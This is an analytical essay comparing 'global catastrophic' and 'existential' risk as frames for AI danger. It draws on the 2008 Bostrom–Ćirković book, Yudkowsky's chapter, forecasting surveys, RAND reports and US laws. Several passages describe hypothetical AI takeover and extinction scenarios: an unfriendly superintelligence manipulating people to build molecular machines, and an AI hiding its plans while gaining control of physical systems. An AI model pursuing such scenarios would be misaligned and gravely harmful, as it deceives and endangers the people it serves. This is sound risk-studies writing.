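# Global catastrophic risk and existential risk as two ways of describing AI danger

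## How the 2008 book Global Catastrophic Risks defines the two categories

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm to people all over the world. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of another disaster that would permanently prevent humanity from achieving most of its potential. Both terms are common in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI), and people often use them interchangeably, although they cover different disasters. A pandemic that killed fifty million people would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one, because humanity would very probably recover.

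Much of today's usage goes back to *Global Catastrophic Risks*, published by Oxford University Press in 2008. Its editors, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astrobiologist Milan Ćirković, were both affiliated with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which has since closed. The book's 22 chapters cover topics including asteroids, supervolcanoes, pandemics, nuclear war and totalitarian government, and Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote the chapter on AI. In their introduction, the editors define both terms and explain how they think the two are related.

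### Ten million deaths or ten trillion dollars

Bostrom and Ćirković admit at the outset that their term "lacks a sharp definition". They use it loosely, for anything that might do "serious damage to human well-being on a global scale", including volcanic eruptions, economic collapse, worldwide tyranny and physics experiments that go wrong. The editors ask whether such varied risks form a single subject and think they do, partly because the disasters share mechanisms. A large asteroid, a super-eruption and a nuclear war would all throw soot into the atmosphere and change the climate. There are also practical reasons to study the risks together, since money and attention are scarce, so someone has to compare the risks, and a precaution against one can make another worse. In a review of the book for the journal *Risk Analysis*, Baum accepted this argument and added that only a joint study can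 show which risk is most pressing.

The editors use two reference points to show how large a catastrophe must be to count as global. A disaster that causes 10,000 deaths or 10 billion dollars of damage, such as a major earthquake, does not qualify. One that causes 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of loss, such as an influenza pandemic, does, even if some region is unaffected. The editors deliberately leave the thousandfold range between these figures vague because they see no need yet for an exact cut-off.

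Readers have tended to treat the upper anchor as a threshold. Baum's review already gives the definition as roughly 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars and above, without the grey zone. The Global Challenges Foundation instead sets the threshold at 10% of the world's population, as ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) notes in *Extinction of the human species*. The choice of threshold affects whether the Spanish flu of 1918 counts as a global catastrophe. Estimates of its death toll run from 17.4 million to 100 million, or about 1 to 5% of the people then alive, which plainly qualifies by the 2008 anchors but falls well short of 10%.

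There have been many global catastrophes by the definition in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, but never an existential one. The book's partial list of global catastrophes includes the Black Death, the Taiping Rebellion, both world wars and the famine of China's Great Leap Forward.

### Scope, intensity and probability

The editors describe the severity of a risk with three variables. Scope is the number of people (and other beings that matter morally) whom a disaster would affect. It ranges from personal (one person) through local and global to trans-generational (everyone who could ever exist). Intensity is how badly the disaster would affect each of them. It can be imperceptible (barely noticeable), endurable (harmful without ruining life altogether), or terminal (causing death or a drastic, permanent drop in quality of life). Probability is how likely the disaster is, according to the best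 judgement that current evidence allows.

Probability here depends on what people know. The editors give the example of a cave that may contain a lion. For someone who cannot tell, the cave is unsafe even if it is empty. They therefore include dangers that probably aren't real, such as a particle collider destroying the planet. They also include dangers from technology that nobody had yet built, and cite the AI chapter as an example.

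*Global Catastrophic Risks* places risks on a chart with four rows for scope and three columns for intensity. A fatal car crash belongs in the bottom right cell, with one victim and a terminal outcome. The Spanish flu sits two rows higher and one column to the left, at global scope and endurable intensity, because it killed tens of millions but most people lived and societies carried on. Human extinction goes in the top right cell because it would also prevent future generations from being born. Global catastrophic risks fill the four cells at the upper right, where scope is global or trans-generational and intensity is endurable or terminal. Existential risks occupy only the top right cell. Torres (2015) reads the figure the same way in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*.

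The editors put ageing, with a question mark, just below that corner, at global scope and terminal intensity. It falls outside the corner because, although it kills people everywhere, new generations keep arriving and the species survives. The editors also say the chart could be extended. A row above the top one could hold "cosmic" disasters, which would ruin the prospects for intelligent life across the whole region of the universe that Earth could ever influence. A column to the right of "terminal" could hold "hellish" ones, such as permanent slavery, which many people would consider worse than death.

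### Why the editors single out existential risks

The 2008 book defines an existential risk as one that threatens either the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or a permanent and drastic fall in its quality, compared with what would otherwise have been possible. Nobody could recover from such an event or learn from it. Bostrom had already argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that people learned to cope with poisonous foods, epidemics and car accidents through repeated trial and error, but that an existential disaster permits only one trial, so precautions have to come first.

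The historical record is also a poor guide to extinction risk. Only survivors can collect the data, so humanity's survival so far is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. This bias is called an observation selection effect, and Ćirković devoted a chapter to it.

The editors, Bostrom and Ćirković, concede that how much worse an existential catastrophe would be than a merely global one depends on moral theory, specifically on how much weight possible future people should get. Someone who counts only people now alive would rate the death of all eight billion as about twice as bad as the death of four billion. The ratio is much larger for someone who also counts everybody who might otherwise be born. The Future of Humanity Institute supposed in its FAQ *Existential Risk* that a billion people could live on Earth for another billion years, which comes to at least 10^16 lives. On that count,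 extinction is millions of times worse than losing four billion people and recovering. The editors add in a footnote that, for many theories that sum up welfare, maximising expected value amounts in practice to minimising existential risk, though they warn that such theories have problems with infinite quantities.

The editors say that they wanted to encourage the study of existential risk, but chose a wider subject because they thought it better to lay a broad foundation for thinking about big risks in general. The wider category also has an advantage, because readers can care about ten million deaths without first taking a position on the moral importance of future generations.

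### Is every existential risk a global catastrophic risk?

Bostrom has changed the wording of the definition of existential risk over time. In 2002 the outcome had to annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The chart in that paper had six cells and no trans-generational row, so an existential risk was one that was both global and terminal, with "global" meaning all of humankind and its successors. The 2008 definition replaced "potential" with "quality of life". In a 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom returned to "potential", but now required the extinction to be "premature" and the lost potential to be for "desirable future development". "Premature" allows for the fact that the universe will not stay habitable forever, and "desirable" makes a value judgement an explicit part of the definition.

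Under all three wordings, extinction is only one kind of existential catastrophe. The 2002 paper sorts these catastrophes into "bangs", which are sudden extinctions; "crunches", in which humans survive but never develop into anything greater; "shrieks", in which humans do develop into something greater, but reach only a narrow part of what was desirable; and "whimpers", in which an advanced civilisation gradually loses what people value. Much of the literature concentrates on bangs. In a review of what could kill everyone, ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that "existential risk" is broader than "extinction risk" but uses the two terms interchangeably.

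Existential outcomes short of extinction cast doubt on the editors' claim that existential risks are a subset of global catastrophic ones. The claim is true by construction on their chart, where the corner cell lies inside the block of four, but it is much less secure when global catastrophes are measured by deaths and dollars. For example, technology and living standards might rise a little above today's level and then stop for good, far below what was achievable. Bostrom calls this plateauing and classes it as existential, though nobody need die of it. Aird (2020), in *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes*, concluded from such cases that the subset claim fails. Aird also uses the philosopher Toby Ord's example of a "desired dystopia", in which most people are content with a deeply flawed world, perhaps one that has locked in a single fundamentalist religion,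 and never recognise it as a disaster.

Aird seems right about this, because the two definitions use different baselines. The existential definition compares the future with what could have been, while a death toll or damage bill measures the loss of what people already had. Counting income the world never earns as economic loss would keep existential risks within the wider category, since a permanent plateau would easily pass 10 trillion dollars. But slightly slower growth would eventually pass it too, so the threshold would no longer separate catastrophes from anything else. The other option is to redefine the wider term. Aird quotes a definition by the biosecurity researcher Jaime Yassif, on which a global catastrophic risk is something that could permanently alter civilisation's course and undermine its long-term potential. This definition includes existential risks but excludes the Spanish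 flu. For AI, the difference in baselines matters in practice because a slow, bloodless slide into a bad permanent order would not trigger a rule based on deaths and dollars.

### How much has to be lost

"Drastic" and "potential" are still vague words. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, tried to make them more precise by comparing definitions based on extinction, value lost, expected value lost and potential lost. Extinction alone is too narrow for Greaves, because it leaves out a dictatorship that uses advanced technology to keep the whole world in misery permanently. A definition based on the value actually lost would include the dictatorship, but nobody living under it could be sure that the catastrophe had happened, because the regime might still fall. The difficulty with potential is that, if it means the best future still possible, a dictatorship with a 1% chance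 of being overthrown has destroyed none of it, because that future could still happen.

Greaves therefore prefers expected value, in which each possible future counts in proportion to its probability. Let V be the expected value of the future as things stand, V(C) its expected value if some event C occurs, and V(X) its expected value if humanity went painlessly extinct at once. Then C is an existential catastrophe if

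V − V(C) > α × (V − V(X))

where α is a large fraction. Greaves suggests 90%, and would also accept 50%. To see how it works, set the present outlook at 100 and extinction at 0. If the dictatorship is worth nothing and a successful revolt would restore the full 100, the 1% chance leaves an expected value of 1. The loss is 99, so the takeover counts on either setting.

Greaves requires that the loss be permanent and that V(C) reflect what the event causes, not what it reveals. Without the second condition, the day people discovered that their dictatorship was unbreakable would count as an existential catastrophe, even though the discovery only revealed an earlier one.

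Greaves acknowledges a weakness in the formula: it measures events against extinction, and not everyone thinks that early extinction would be very bad. Some theories give far more weight to suffering than to happiness, and some hold that never being born wrongs no one. On these views, V − V(X) may be small or even negative, and the formula then picks out the wrong events. For simplicity, Greaves assumes that extinction would be enormously bad, but leaves open the possibility that it would not be.

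### Human extinction with AI successors

Bostrom's definitions all concern Earth-originating intelligent life, which would include an AI. The Future of Humanity Institute's FAQ accordingly explains that "humanity" there does not mean *Homo sapiens*. If people merged with intelligent machines, or replaced themselves with them, this would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe, though it might be if the new beings' lives were far worse than human ones. Greaves agrees, provided that the successors are sentient as well as intelligent. A footnote adds that even non-sentient machines might be acceptable successors if they went on to create large numbers of other beings with good lives.

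This fits poorly with one of Bostrom's own examples from 2002. People ask a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. Bostrom lists this as a bang, an extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life, even though an extremely intelligent system from Earth is still running. The label fits only if a calculating device does not count as the right kind of life. Whether the death of every human is an existential catastrophe therefore depends partly on what kind of thing survives.

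Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, objects to this in *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), an essay in the online magazine AI Frontiers. According to Hendrycks, the Future of Humanity Institute sometimes distinguished "x-risk", a threat to any Earth-originating intelligent life, from "hx-risk", a threat to humans in particular. If humanity disappeared and blissful AIs inherited the universe, that would count as an hx-risk but hardly as an x-risk. Hendrycks thinks the distinction served to play down human extinction. He also argues that total utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of well-being regardless of which species enjoys it, have great influence inside AI companies and might gamble with human survival to get such a future. The evidence for this last claim is thin. It includes an estimate by the Berkeley researcher Andrew Critch that about 10% of AI professionals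 are comfortable with extinction because they expect AI to be morally superior. Hendrycks concedes that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse extinction.

Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum raised further doubts in comments on *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, a post recommending the essay. One said that effective altruists, the movement Hendrycks has in mind, are almost obsessively worried about human extinction, and that a utilitarian may well doubt whether AIs can have well-being at all. Another argued that an AI with the wrong goals would not pursue anyone's well-being, so even someone who hoped for happy successors would have to work out how to give AI the right goals. A third replied that an AI might look after its own well-being very effectively and wipe out humans along the way.

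These arguments are about what utilitarians would do, and settling them would not close the gap in the definition. The wider category does not have that gap, because the violent death of eight billion people is a global catastrophe by the 2008 anchors no matter who inherits the planet. But if people had fewer and fewer children and willingly left the world to machines that flourished, the human species would die out peacefully, and neither of the book's terms would clearly apply.

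## Yudkowsky's chapter on AI and whether its outcomes are all or nothing

Yudkowsky's chapter in the 2008 book describes a much more violent way for machines to replace people. Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to build a safe, advanced AI. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023) recounts that the institute later turned from building such a system to studying its dangers, and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2012. The chapter, which Yudkowsky (2007) also posted online in draft, is titled "Artificial Intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk". The title includes "positive" because Yudkowsky thought a well-made AI could remove most of the other threats in the book.

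The book's editors wrote that AI was not an imminent global catastrophic risk, and that its seriousness was more open to dispute than that of pandemics. But they thought that, in the long term, AI smarter than people was arguably the main challenge humanity would face.

### Giant cheesecakes

Insurers can estimate the yearly probability of some disasters, and physicists can use well-tested theory to show that a collider will almost certainly not destroy the planet, but neither method works for AI. Yudkowsky thinks this makes AI more worrying, because people easily come to believe they understand it when they don't.

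Anthropomorphism is one source of false confidence. Humans evolved to predict other people by imagining themselves in their place, which works because all humans have much the same brain. This method fails for minds of another design, and Yudkowsky says two AIs could have less in common than a person and a petunia. The habit is also hard to break. When the psychologists Barrett and Keil told people stories about Uncomp, a fictional computer that could sense every square centimetre of the Earth, people still talked about it as if it had human limits.

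A second mistake is to conclude that an AI would do something just because it could. Yudkowsky calls this the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake, after the argument that the future will be full of enormous cheesecakes because a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities. People commit the same fallacy when they argue that a powerful AI will wipe out humanity, or cure diseases, because it could, without showing that it would have a motive to do so.

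Yudkowsky describes intelligence as an optimisation process, a system that hits small targets in a huge space of possibilities, so that he can discuss motive without picturing a human mind. If a friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know, you can't predict the turns, but you can predict where you will end up. Similarly, people may be able to foresee what a superintelligence will achieve if they know its target, even when they can't foresee its methods. The safety problem is therefore to choose the target well. Yudkowsky uses the name Friendly AI both for an AI whose goals reliably benefit humanity and for the knowledge needed to build one.

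A common objection is that any sufficiently powerful AI could rewrite its own code and remove whatever goals its makers gave it. Yudkowsky replies that this is the cheesecake fallacy again, because an AI that can change its goals still needs a reason to do so. He would not knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he currently doesn't want people to die.

### Smiling faces

Yudkowsky measures failure by Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe and divides failures into philosophical and technical ones. A philosophical failure means building the wrong thing. His example is a programmer who believes that communism will make everyone happy and builds an AI to impose it. The programmer has given the AI a means (communism) instead of the end (happiness), so the AI will keep imposing communism even after learning that it makes people miserable.

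In a technical failure, the code does something its author did not expect. Yudkowsky tells a story, which he admits may be apocryphal, about a neural network the US Army wanted to use to spot camouflaged tanks. It passed the researchers' tests but failed at the Pentagon. The network had learned to recognise the weather, because the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and those without on sunny days.

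He then applies the lesson to a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. Machines would learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and engineers would then build this learned recognition into more intelligent machines as their basic emotional values. While such an AI is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people. Once it is superintelligent and can rearrange matter, it might find it easier to fill the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiling faces. The design would look safe during testing and fail when nobody could still correct it.

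In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) accused Yudkowsky of preferring drama to truth. He wrote that even a simple neural network can learn to tell a tiny smiley from a human face. Yudkowsky's example also seemed to him to contradict itself, since it required an AI clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to see the difference.

Yudkowsky answers that a superintelligence could know exactly what its programmers meant and still have no goal of doing it. The code is the AI, so programmers don't hand it over for the AI to inspect and return if it looks wrong. An instruction to do what people mean would also need careful design. If the programmers defined it as maximizing their own satisfaction with the code, the AI might alter their brains to make them satisfied.

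Hibbard is right that engineers could train a network to reject tiny faces, but they would have to anticipate that loophole and every other one. His charge of contradiction confuses what an AI knows with what its goals are. The example is weaker against a design Hibbard favoured, in which people's expressions of agreement keep correcting the machine's definition of happiness. To show that this design fails, Yudkowsky has to assume that the AI would become able to resist or seize control of the correction, which depends on how powerful it becomes and how quickly.

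### Fermi's pile

Yudkowsky's main reason for expecting a sudden jump is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design and so becomes better at making further improvements. Sceptics pointed out that AI research had always been slow. He replied with the story of the first self-sustaining nuclear reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team produced in a Chicago squash court on 2 December 1942.

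The team had stacked uranium and graphite in layers. The important number was k, the average number of further fissions that each fission caused. Below 1 the reaction dies away, and above 1 it grows. Fermi calculated in advance that k would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers. When the team pulled out the last control rod the next day, k rose to 1.0006 and the reaction doubled every two minutes. A generation of neutrons lasted about a tenth of a second, so two minutes contained about 1,200 generations, and

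1.0006^1200 ≈ 2

In the analogy, improvements to an AI take the place of fissions. If each improvement leads on average to 0.9994 more, a single one starts a chain of about 1,700 before the process stops. If each leads to 1.0006 more, the chain keeps growing. Researchers adding abilities slowly and steadily could cross from the first case to the second without doing anything unusual.

So gradual work can have abrupt results, and slow progress in a research field is poor evidence about the speed of what it builds. But the story is no reason to think that k for an AI would stay above 1. Each improvement might be harder to find than the last, and nobody has a theory that predicts the threshold as Fermi's did. Yudkowsky himself calls the comparison only "loosely analogous" and says he cannot do a precise calculation.

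One detail of the story also weakens the argument for a sudden explosion. For every 100 fissions, 242 neutrons came out almost at once and another 1.58 came out about ten seconds later. The late neutrons made the pile controllable, because without them the same k would have doubled the reaction every tenth of a second. Whether people can control a growing process therefore depends on the length of each cycle as well as on k. For AI, long training runs, experiments and the time needed to build chip factories might lengthen the cycle as the late neutrons did.

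Yudkowsky has other reasons for expecting a jump. Human brains are only about three times as large as those of chimpanzees, yet humans went from caves to skyscrapers. A promising AI might also attract enough money for a thousand times more computing power. And an AI might cross the gap between a village idiot and Einstein in a month, because that gap is tiny on a scale that includes all possible minds. It looks enormous to people because they compare an AI with other people.

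### Completely safe or altogether doomed

Yudkowsky uses "existential" and "global catastrophic" almost interchangeably, and rarely applies the wider term to anything smaller than the end of humanity. One exception is his discussion of an AI that stops at about the level of a human genius. He calls the global catastrophic risks in that case "relatively mild", because a hostile AI would be little worse than a hostile genius. But he thinks the outcome could still be existential if there were many such AIs, since they might win a war against humans, or gain control of the economy and devote the future to worthless goals.

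Yudkowsky doubts that AI would stop there. Physics would allow a brain to run a million times faster than a human one and do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. In one scenario, such an AI designs proteins, orders the DNA by email, tricks or pays someone to mix the vials, and uses the result to build molecular machines, perhaps within a week. It would not need to hate people to kill them. They would die because, in his words, "you are made out of atoms that it can use for something else".

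The outcome then depends on the first AI to pass the threshold. Yudkowsky assumes that an unfriendly AI in this position could exterminate humanity, and that a Friendly one could stop any hostile rival. A Friendly AI could also help against other dangers, so he wanted it to arrive before advanced nanotechnology. He suspects that, in practice, humanity's only options are "becoming smarter or becoming extinct".

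In another chapter, the economist Robin Hanson compared disasters to a slip on the stairs, which is dangerous mainly because it can lead to a long fall. A war or plague can likewise do most of its damage by causing society to break down afterwards. The editors, Bostrom and Ćirković, wrote in their introduction to Hanson's chapter that this comparison did not apply to superintelligence as Yudkowsky envisaged it, where people might be "either completely safe or altogether doomed", with little chance of anything in between.

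If that is right, the book's two categories include nearly the same AI disasters, because almost any that killed ten million people would go on to kill everyone. A policy against AI catastrophes would then cover nearly the same events as a policy against AI extinction, whereas for pandemics the two policies would be very different.

But the claim that outcomes are all or nothing depends on the jump in intelligence. Yudkowsky accepts that if no single AI could do global damage, a majority of Friendly AIs might hold off the rest, helped by laws that penalise careless developers. Failures could then vary in severity. He recommends planning for the jump anyway, because a bridge built for trucks will also carry cars. That is a good reason to design for the worst case, but it isn't evidence that intermediate outcomes are unlikely.

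Yudkowsky has since become much gloomier. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, the institute's president, argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die. They see almost no chance of a safe outcome unless people hold off building one. In 2008 Yudkowsky would not argue for limits on supercomputers and thought it far easier to raise 100 million dollars than to change world politics, but the 2025 book calls for an international ban and controls on AI chips.

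### Forecasts of catastrophe and extinction

One way to test the claim is to ask people for separate probabilities of catastrophe and extinction. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did this in 2022 with 169 participants. About half were experts, and the rest were superforecasters, people with an excellent record on short-term questions. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a world population below 5,000. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the organisers, gives these medians for 2100 (the last column is the third divided by the second):

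| Risk and forecasters | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction as a share of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, AI experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| AI, superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Nuclear war, superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
| Engineered pathogens, superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1% |

Both groups seem to think that most AI catastrophes would leave survivors. If they thought AI disasters were all or nothing, the two figures in each AI row would be nearly equal. One argument in the tournament was that millions of people live in remote places and an AI would gain little by hunting them down. Still, the share of catastrophes that superforecasters expected to kill everyone was about ten times higher for AI than for nuclear war. They thought AI was more likely than nuclear war to kill everyone, even though they thought nuclear war was more likely to kill a tenth of humanity.

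Their share for AI also rises with time, from 1% for disasters by 2030 to 4% by 2050 and 18% by 2100. The rise fits part of Yudkowsky's view, since later dates leave more time for extremely powerful systems to appear.

These percentages are rough, because dividing one group median by another does not give the typical person's view. The definitions also skew them in opposite directions. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, 80 times the 2008 book's upper anchor, so counting all global catastrophes would make extinction a smaller share. But the extinction question leaves out futures in which people survive but permanently lose control. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, expects such a loss if companies build superintelligence without better alignment, and adds that "most people could die", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*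 (2026). Such a loss would be an existential catastrophe, though not necessarily extinction. Popular estimates of "p(doom)" obscure this distinction, because some people mean extinction by "doom" and others include the collapse of civilisation, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out.

There are reasons to doubt the numbers. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not bring specialists and superforecasters materially closer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, so their record so far does not settle which group to believe.

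The extinction figures are especially unreliable. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, a reader noted that the public's estimates were about a million times lower when the question asked for odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute thought the effect would be weaker among the tournament's participants, but nobody had measured it.

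Newer surveys also point to a wide range of outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) surveyed a panel in May and June 2026. The median expert put the chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The published highlights give no separate figure for extinction, but they include a much smaller disaster, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Experts gave this a 62% chance by 2050 and superforecasters 70%. Even with rapid progress, experts gave the larger catastrophe only a 5% chance by 2050, so they evidently expect most AI disasters to fall far short of it.

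MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey of 272 experts that used a threshold between those two. An outcome counted as a catastrophe if, for example, it involved more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars of damage, or the collapse of democratic norms. The experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of such an outcome between 2025 and 2030, the period given in Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026). These estimates look far more alarming than the tournament's, but the survey's threshold for damage is only a hundredth of the 2008 book's ten trillion dollars.

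### Small harms that add up

All these surveys treat smaller disasters as alternatives to larger ones. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that smaller disasters could also lead to larger ones. On the usual "decisive" view, an existential catastrophe is one abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. On Kasirzadeh's "accumulative" view, a long series of lesser disruptions weakens society until another shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Greenhouse gas emissions are similar, since each one matters little but the total may change the climate irreversibly.

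In this mechanism, a local failure spreads through systems that depend on one another, feedback makes it larger, and past some threshold a small push can change the whole system. Kasirzadeh illustrates this with an imagined world in 2040. Personalised propaganda has made public debate nearly impossible, hackers use household devices to attack power grids, small laboratories design pathogens with AI, and governments watch everyone. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. People usually class such problems as ethical or social risks of AI and discuss them separately from extinction, but in this scenario each makes the others harder to deal with.

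This is close to Hanson's staircase, applied to the one technology the editors had set apart. If Kasirzadeh is right, a global catastrophe from AI need not be existential in itself, but preventing it may still reduce existential risk.

The hardest part to show is that the collapse would be permanent. Humanity recovered from the Black Death and two world wars, and Kasirzadeh leaves open where the critical thresholds lie. Lasting tyranny seems a more plausible outcome than general ruin, because a government with AI surveillance could prevent recovery. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel offers a little evidence. If AI progress is rapid, its median expert sees a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. That would be a serious loss of freedom, but far short of a permanent worldwide regime.

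Small disasters might also make large ones less likely. Some of the panel's forecasters expected early accidents to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. Kasirzadeh's argument, by contrast, depends on each crisis leaving institutions less able to handle the next.

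## How laws and government reports define catastrophe from AI

In December 2022, the US Congress put the terms "global catastrophic risk" and "existential risk" into law in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which covers disasters of every kind. Three US states have since passed laws specifically about AI companies, and those laws use "catastrophic risk" to refer to much smaller disasters.

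### How Congress defined the two terms

The U.S. Code defines existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human ..." and global catastrophic risk as the risk of events serious enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale".

Congress defined existential risk more narrowly than Bostrom and Ćirković, whose definition also covered a permanent and drastic fall in the quality of life. If a regime used AI to keep the whole world in misery forever, that would be an existential catastrophe under Greaves's definition but only a global one under the Act. The Act is clearer about extinction because it refers to humans instead of Earth-originating intelligent life, so the death of every human counts as existential whatever happens to the machines. This would include humanity dying out peacefully and leaving the world to flourishing AIs, a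 case that fitted neither of the 2008 terms clearly.

The definition of the wider term includes no death toll or dollar figure. It also concerns civilisation instead of well-being, which could exclude some disasters that the 2008 book included. For example, it is debatable whether the Spanish flu set civilisation back. The original Senate bill, summarised in ProPublica's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), covered events that could "harm, set back, or destroy" civilisation. Congress dropped "destroy" from the final definition, which probably makes no legal difference because any event that destroys civilisation also harms it.

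The Act requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment, and to report to Congress within a year and every ten years after that. It doesn't regulate anyone. The statute's examples of threats include asteroids, supervolcanoes and "emerging technologies", but not AI by name. A ten-year interval is reasonable for supervolcanoes but very long for AI. The Act became law about three weeks after ChatGPT was released, and the second report is not due until December 2033.

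### AI beside five other hazards

The Department of Homeland Security gave the first assessment to a research centre run for it by RAND, a non-profit research organisation. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) reads the Act's definitions broadly. It counts damage to well-being and institutions as well as deaths, and includes slow harms, such as a gradual collapse as people put AI in charge of more and more critical infrastructure.

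They also saw a problem with using ten million deaths as a cut-off. Cancer kills about that many people every year, and cardiovascular disease more than twice as many, yet nobody seems to have these in mind when they talk about global catastrophes. Willis and colleagues concluded that the term makes more sense for new events that might cause civilisation to collapse. Their summary compares six hazards:

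| Hazard | Gravest outcomes listed | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Human disempowerment; greater risk from nuclear war, pandemics and climate change | Deeply uncertain |
| Asteroid or comet about 3 km across | Possible human extinction | About once in 10 million years |
| Nuclear war | Possible human extinction | Estimates for this century range from negligible to over 80% |
| Supervolcano | Damaged ecosystems, unstable societies, deaths | About once in 15,000 years |
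| Severe pandemic | Widespread death and illness, economic and social disruption | No figure |
| Climate change | Deaths, damaged ecosystems, slower growth | Under 1% for warming above 4°C |

The summary mentions extinction for asteroids and nuclear war, but the worst outcome it mentions for AI is disempowerment. Under the Act, a permanent loss of human control would be existential only if everybody also died, so the narrower definition excludes one of the most discussed AI outcomes from the most serious category.

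AI also has the weakest evidence of the six hazards. Geologists can date craters and eruptions, but Willis and colleagues found little data or rigorous modelling on AI catastrophes. They listed ways to prevent one, including human oversight of high-risk decisions and a pause in development until safety protocols exist. However, they marked the response and recovery category as not applicable to AI because the possible outcomes were too uncertain. They advised governments to plan where the evidence is adequate and fund research where it isn't. That is sensible for most hazards, but evidence about a disaster that happens only once may arrive too late to use.

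### Could AI kill everyone?

In 2025 another RAND team studied extinction directly. Michael Vermeer, who led it, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they did not count a collapse with survivors as extinction.

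Vermeer's team considered three ways AI might cause human extinction. Nuclear weapons seemed insufficient, even if an AI could launch all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads. The explosions could not reach everyone, the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all farmland. The team was more sceptical about nuclear extinction than Willis and colleagues, who had listed extinction as a possible result of nuclear war.

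Engineered diseases seemed more dangerous to the team. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave about 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A disease would have to kill about 99.99994% of eight billion people to leave only 5,000. The team thought a combination of pathogens could probably kill close to 100%, but the AI would then have to reach the communities that had isolated themselves.

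The third means was heating the planet. Carbon dioxide would not be enough, since some people could move towards the poles. But some greenhouse gases are far more powerful and last for centuries, and a few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic people make each year, could leave nowhere habitable.

Vermeer concludes that extinction would be extremely hard for an AI to bring about, but not impossible. In Vermeer's analysis, the AI would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems involved, persuade people to help while hiding its plans, and keep operating after society had collapsed.

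The first requirement is doubtful. In Yudkowsky's chapter, people die because an AI wants their atoms for something else, and an AI that released greenhouse gases for industrial purposes would not need extinction as a goal either. Vermeer replies in effect that none of the scenarios could happen by accident, because each requires sustained effort against resistance. This is persuasive for pathogens, because somebody would have to hunt down the survivors, but less so for greenhouse gases, which keep heating the planet on their own. The team also examined only familiar threats, so its findings have little bearing on the molecular machines in Yudkowsky's scenario.

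Vermeer does not want to stop AI development, because its benefits are too valuable to people to give up to avoid a highly uncertain danger. He recommends fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most powerful greenhouse gases, better pandemic surveillance, and AI safety research. Much of this would also prevent smaller disasters, which have been the focus of RAND's later work. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, asked 24 American experts which measures would best reduce the risk of "catastrophic harms", such as cyberattacks, bioweapons and loss of human control.

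### Fifty people or a billion dollars

State legislators chose similar wording. California's legislature passed SB 53 in 2025, after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. Staff of a California State Assembly committee described SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor", with a light touch and an emphasis on transparency. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. In March 2026 she signed amendments that align it with California's law from 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois followed with SB 315, and all three laws share a template, according to the firm's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

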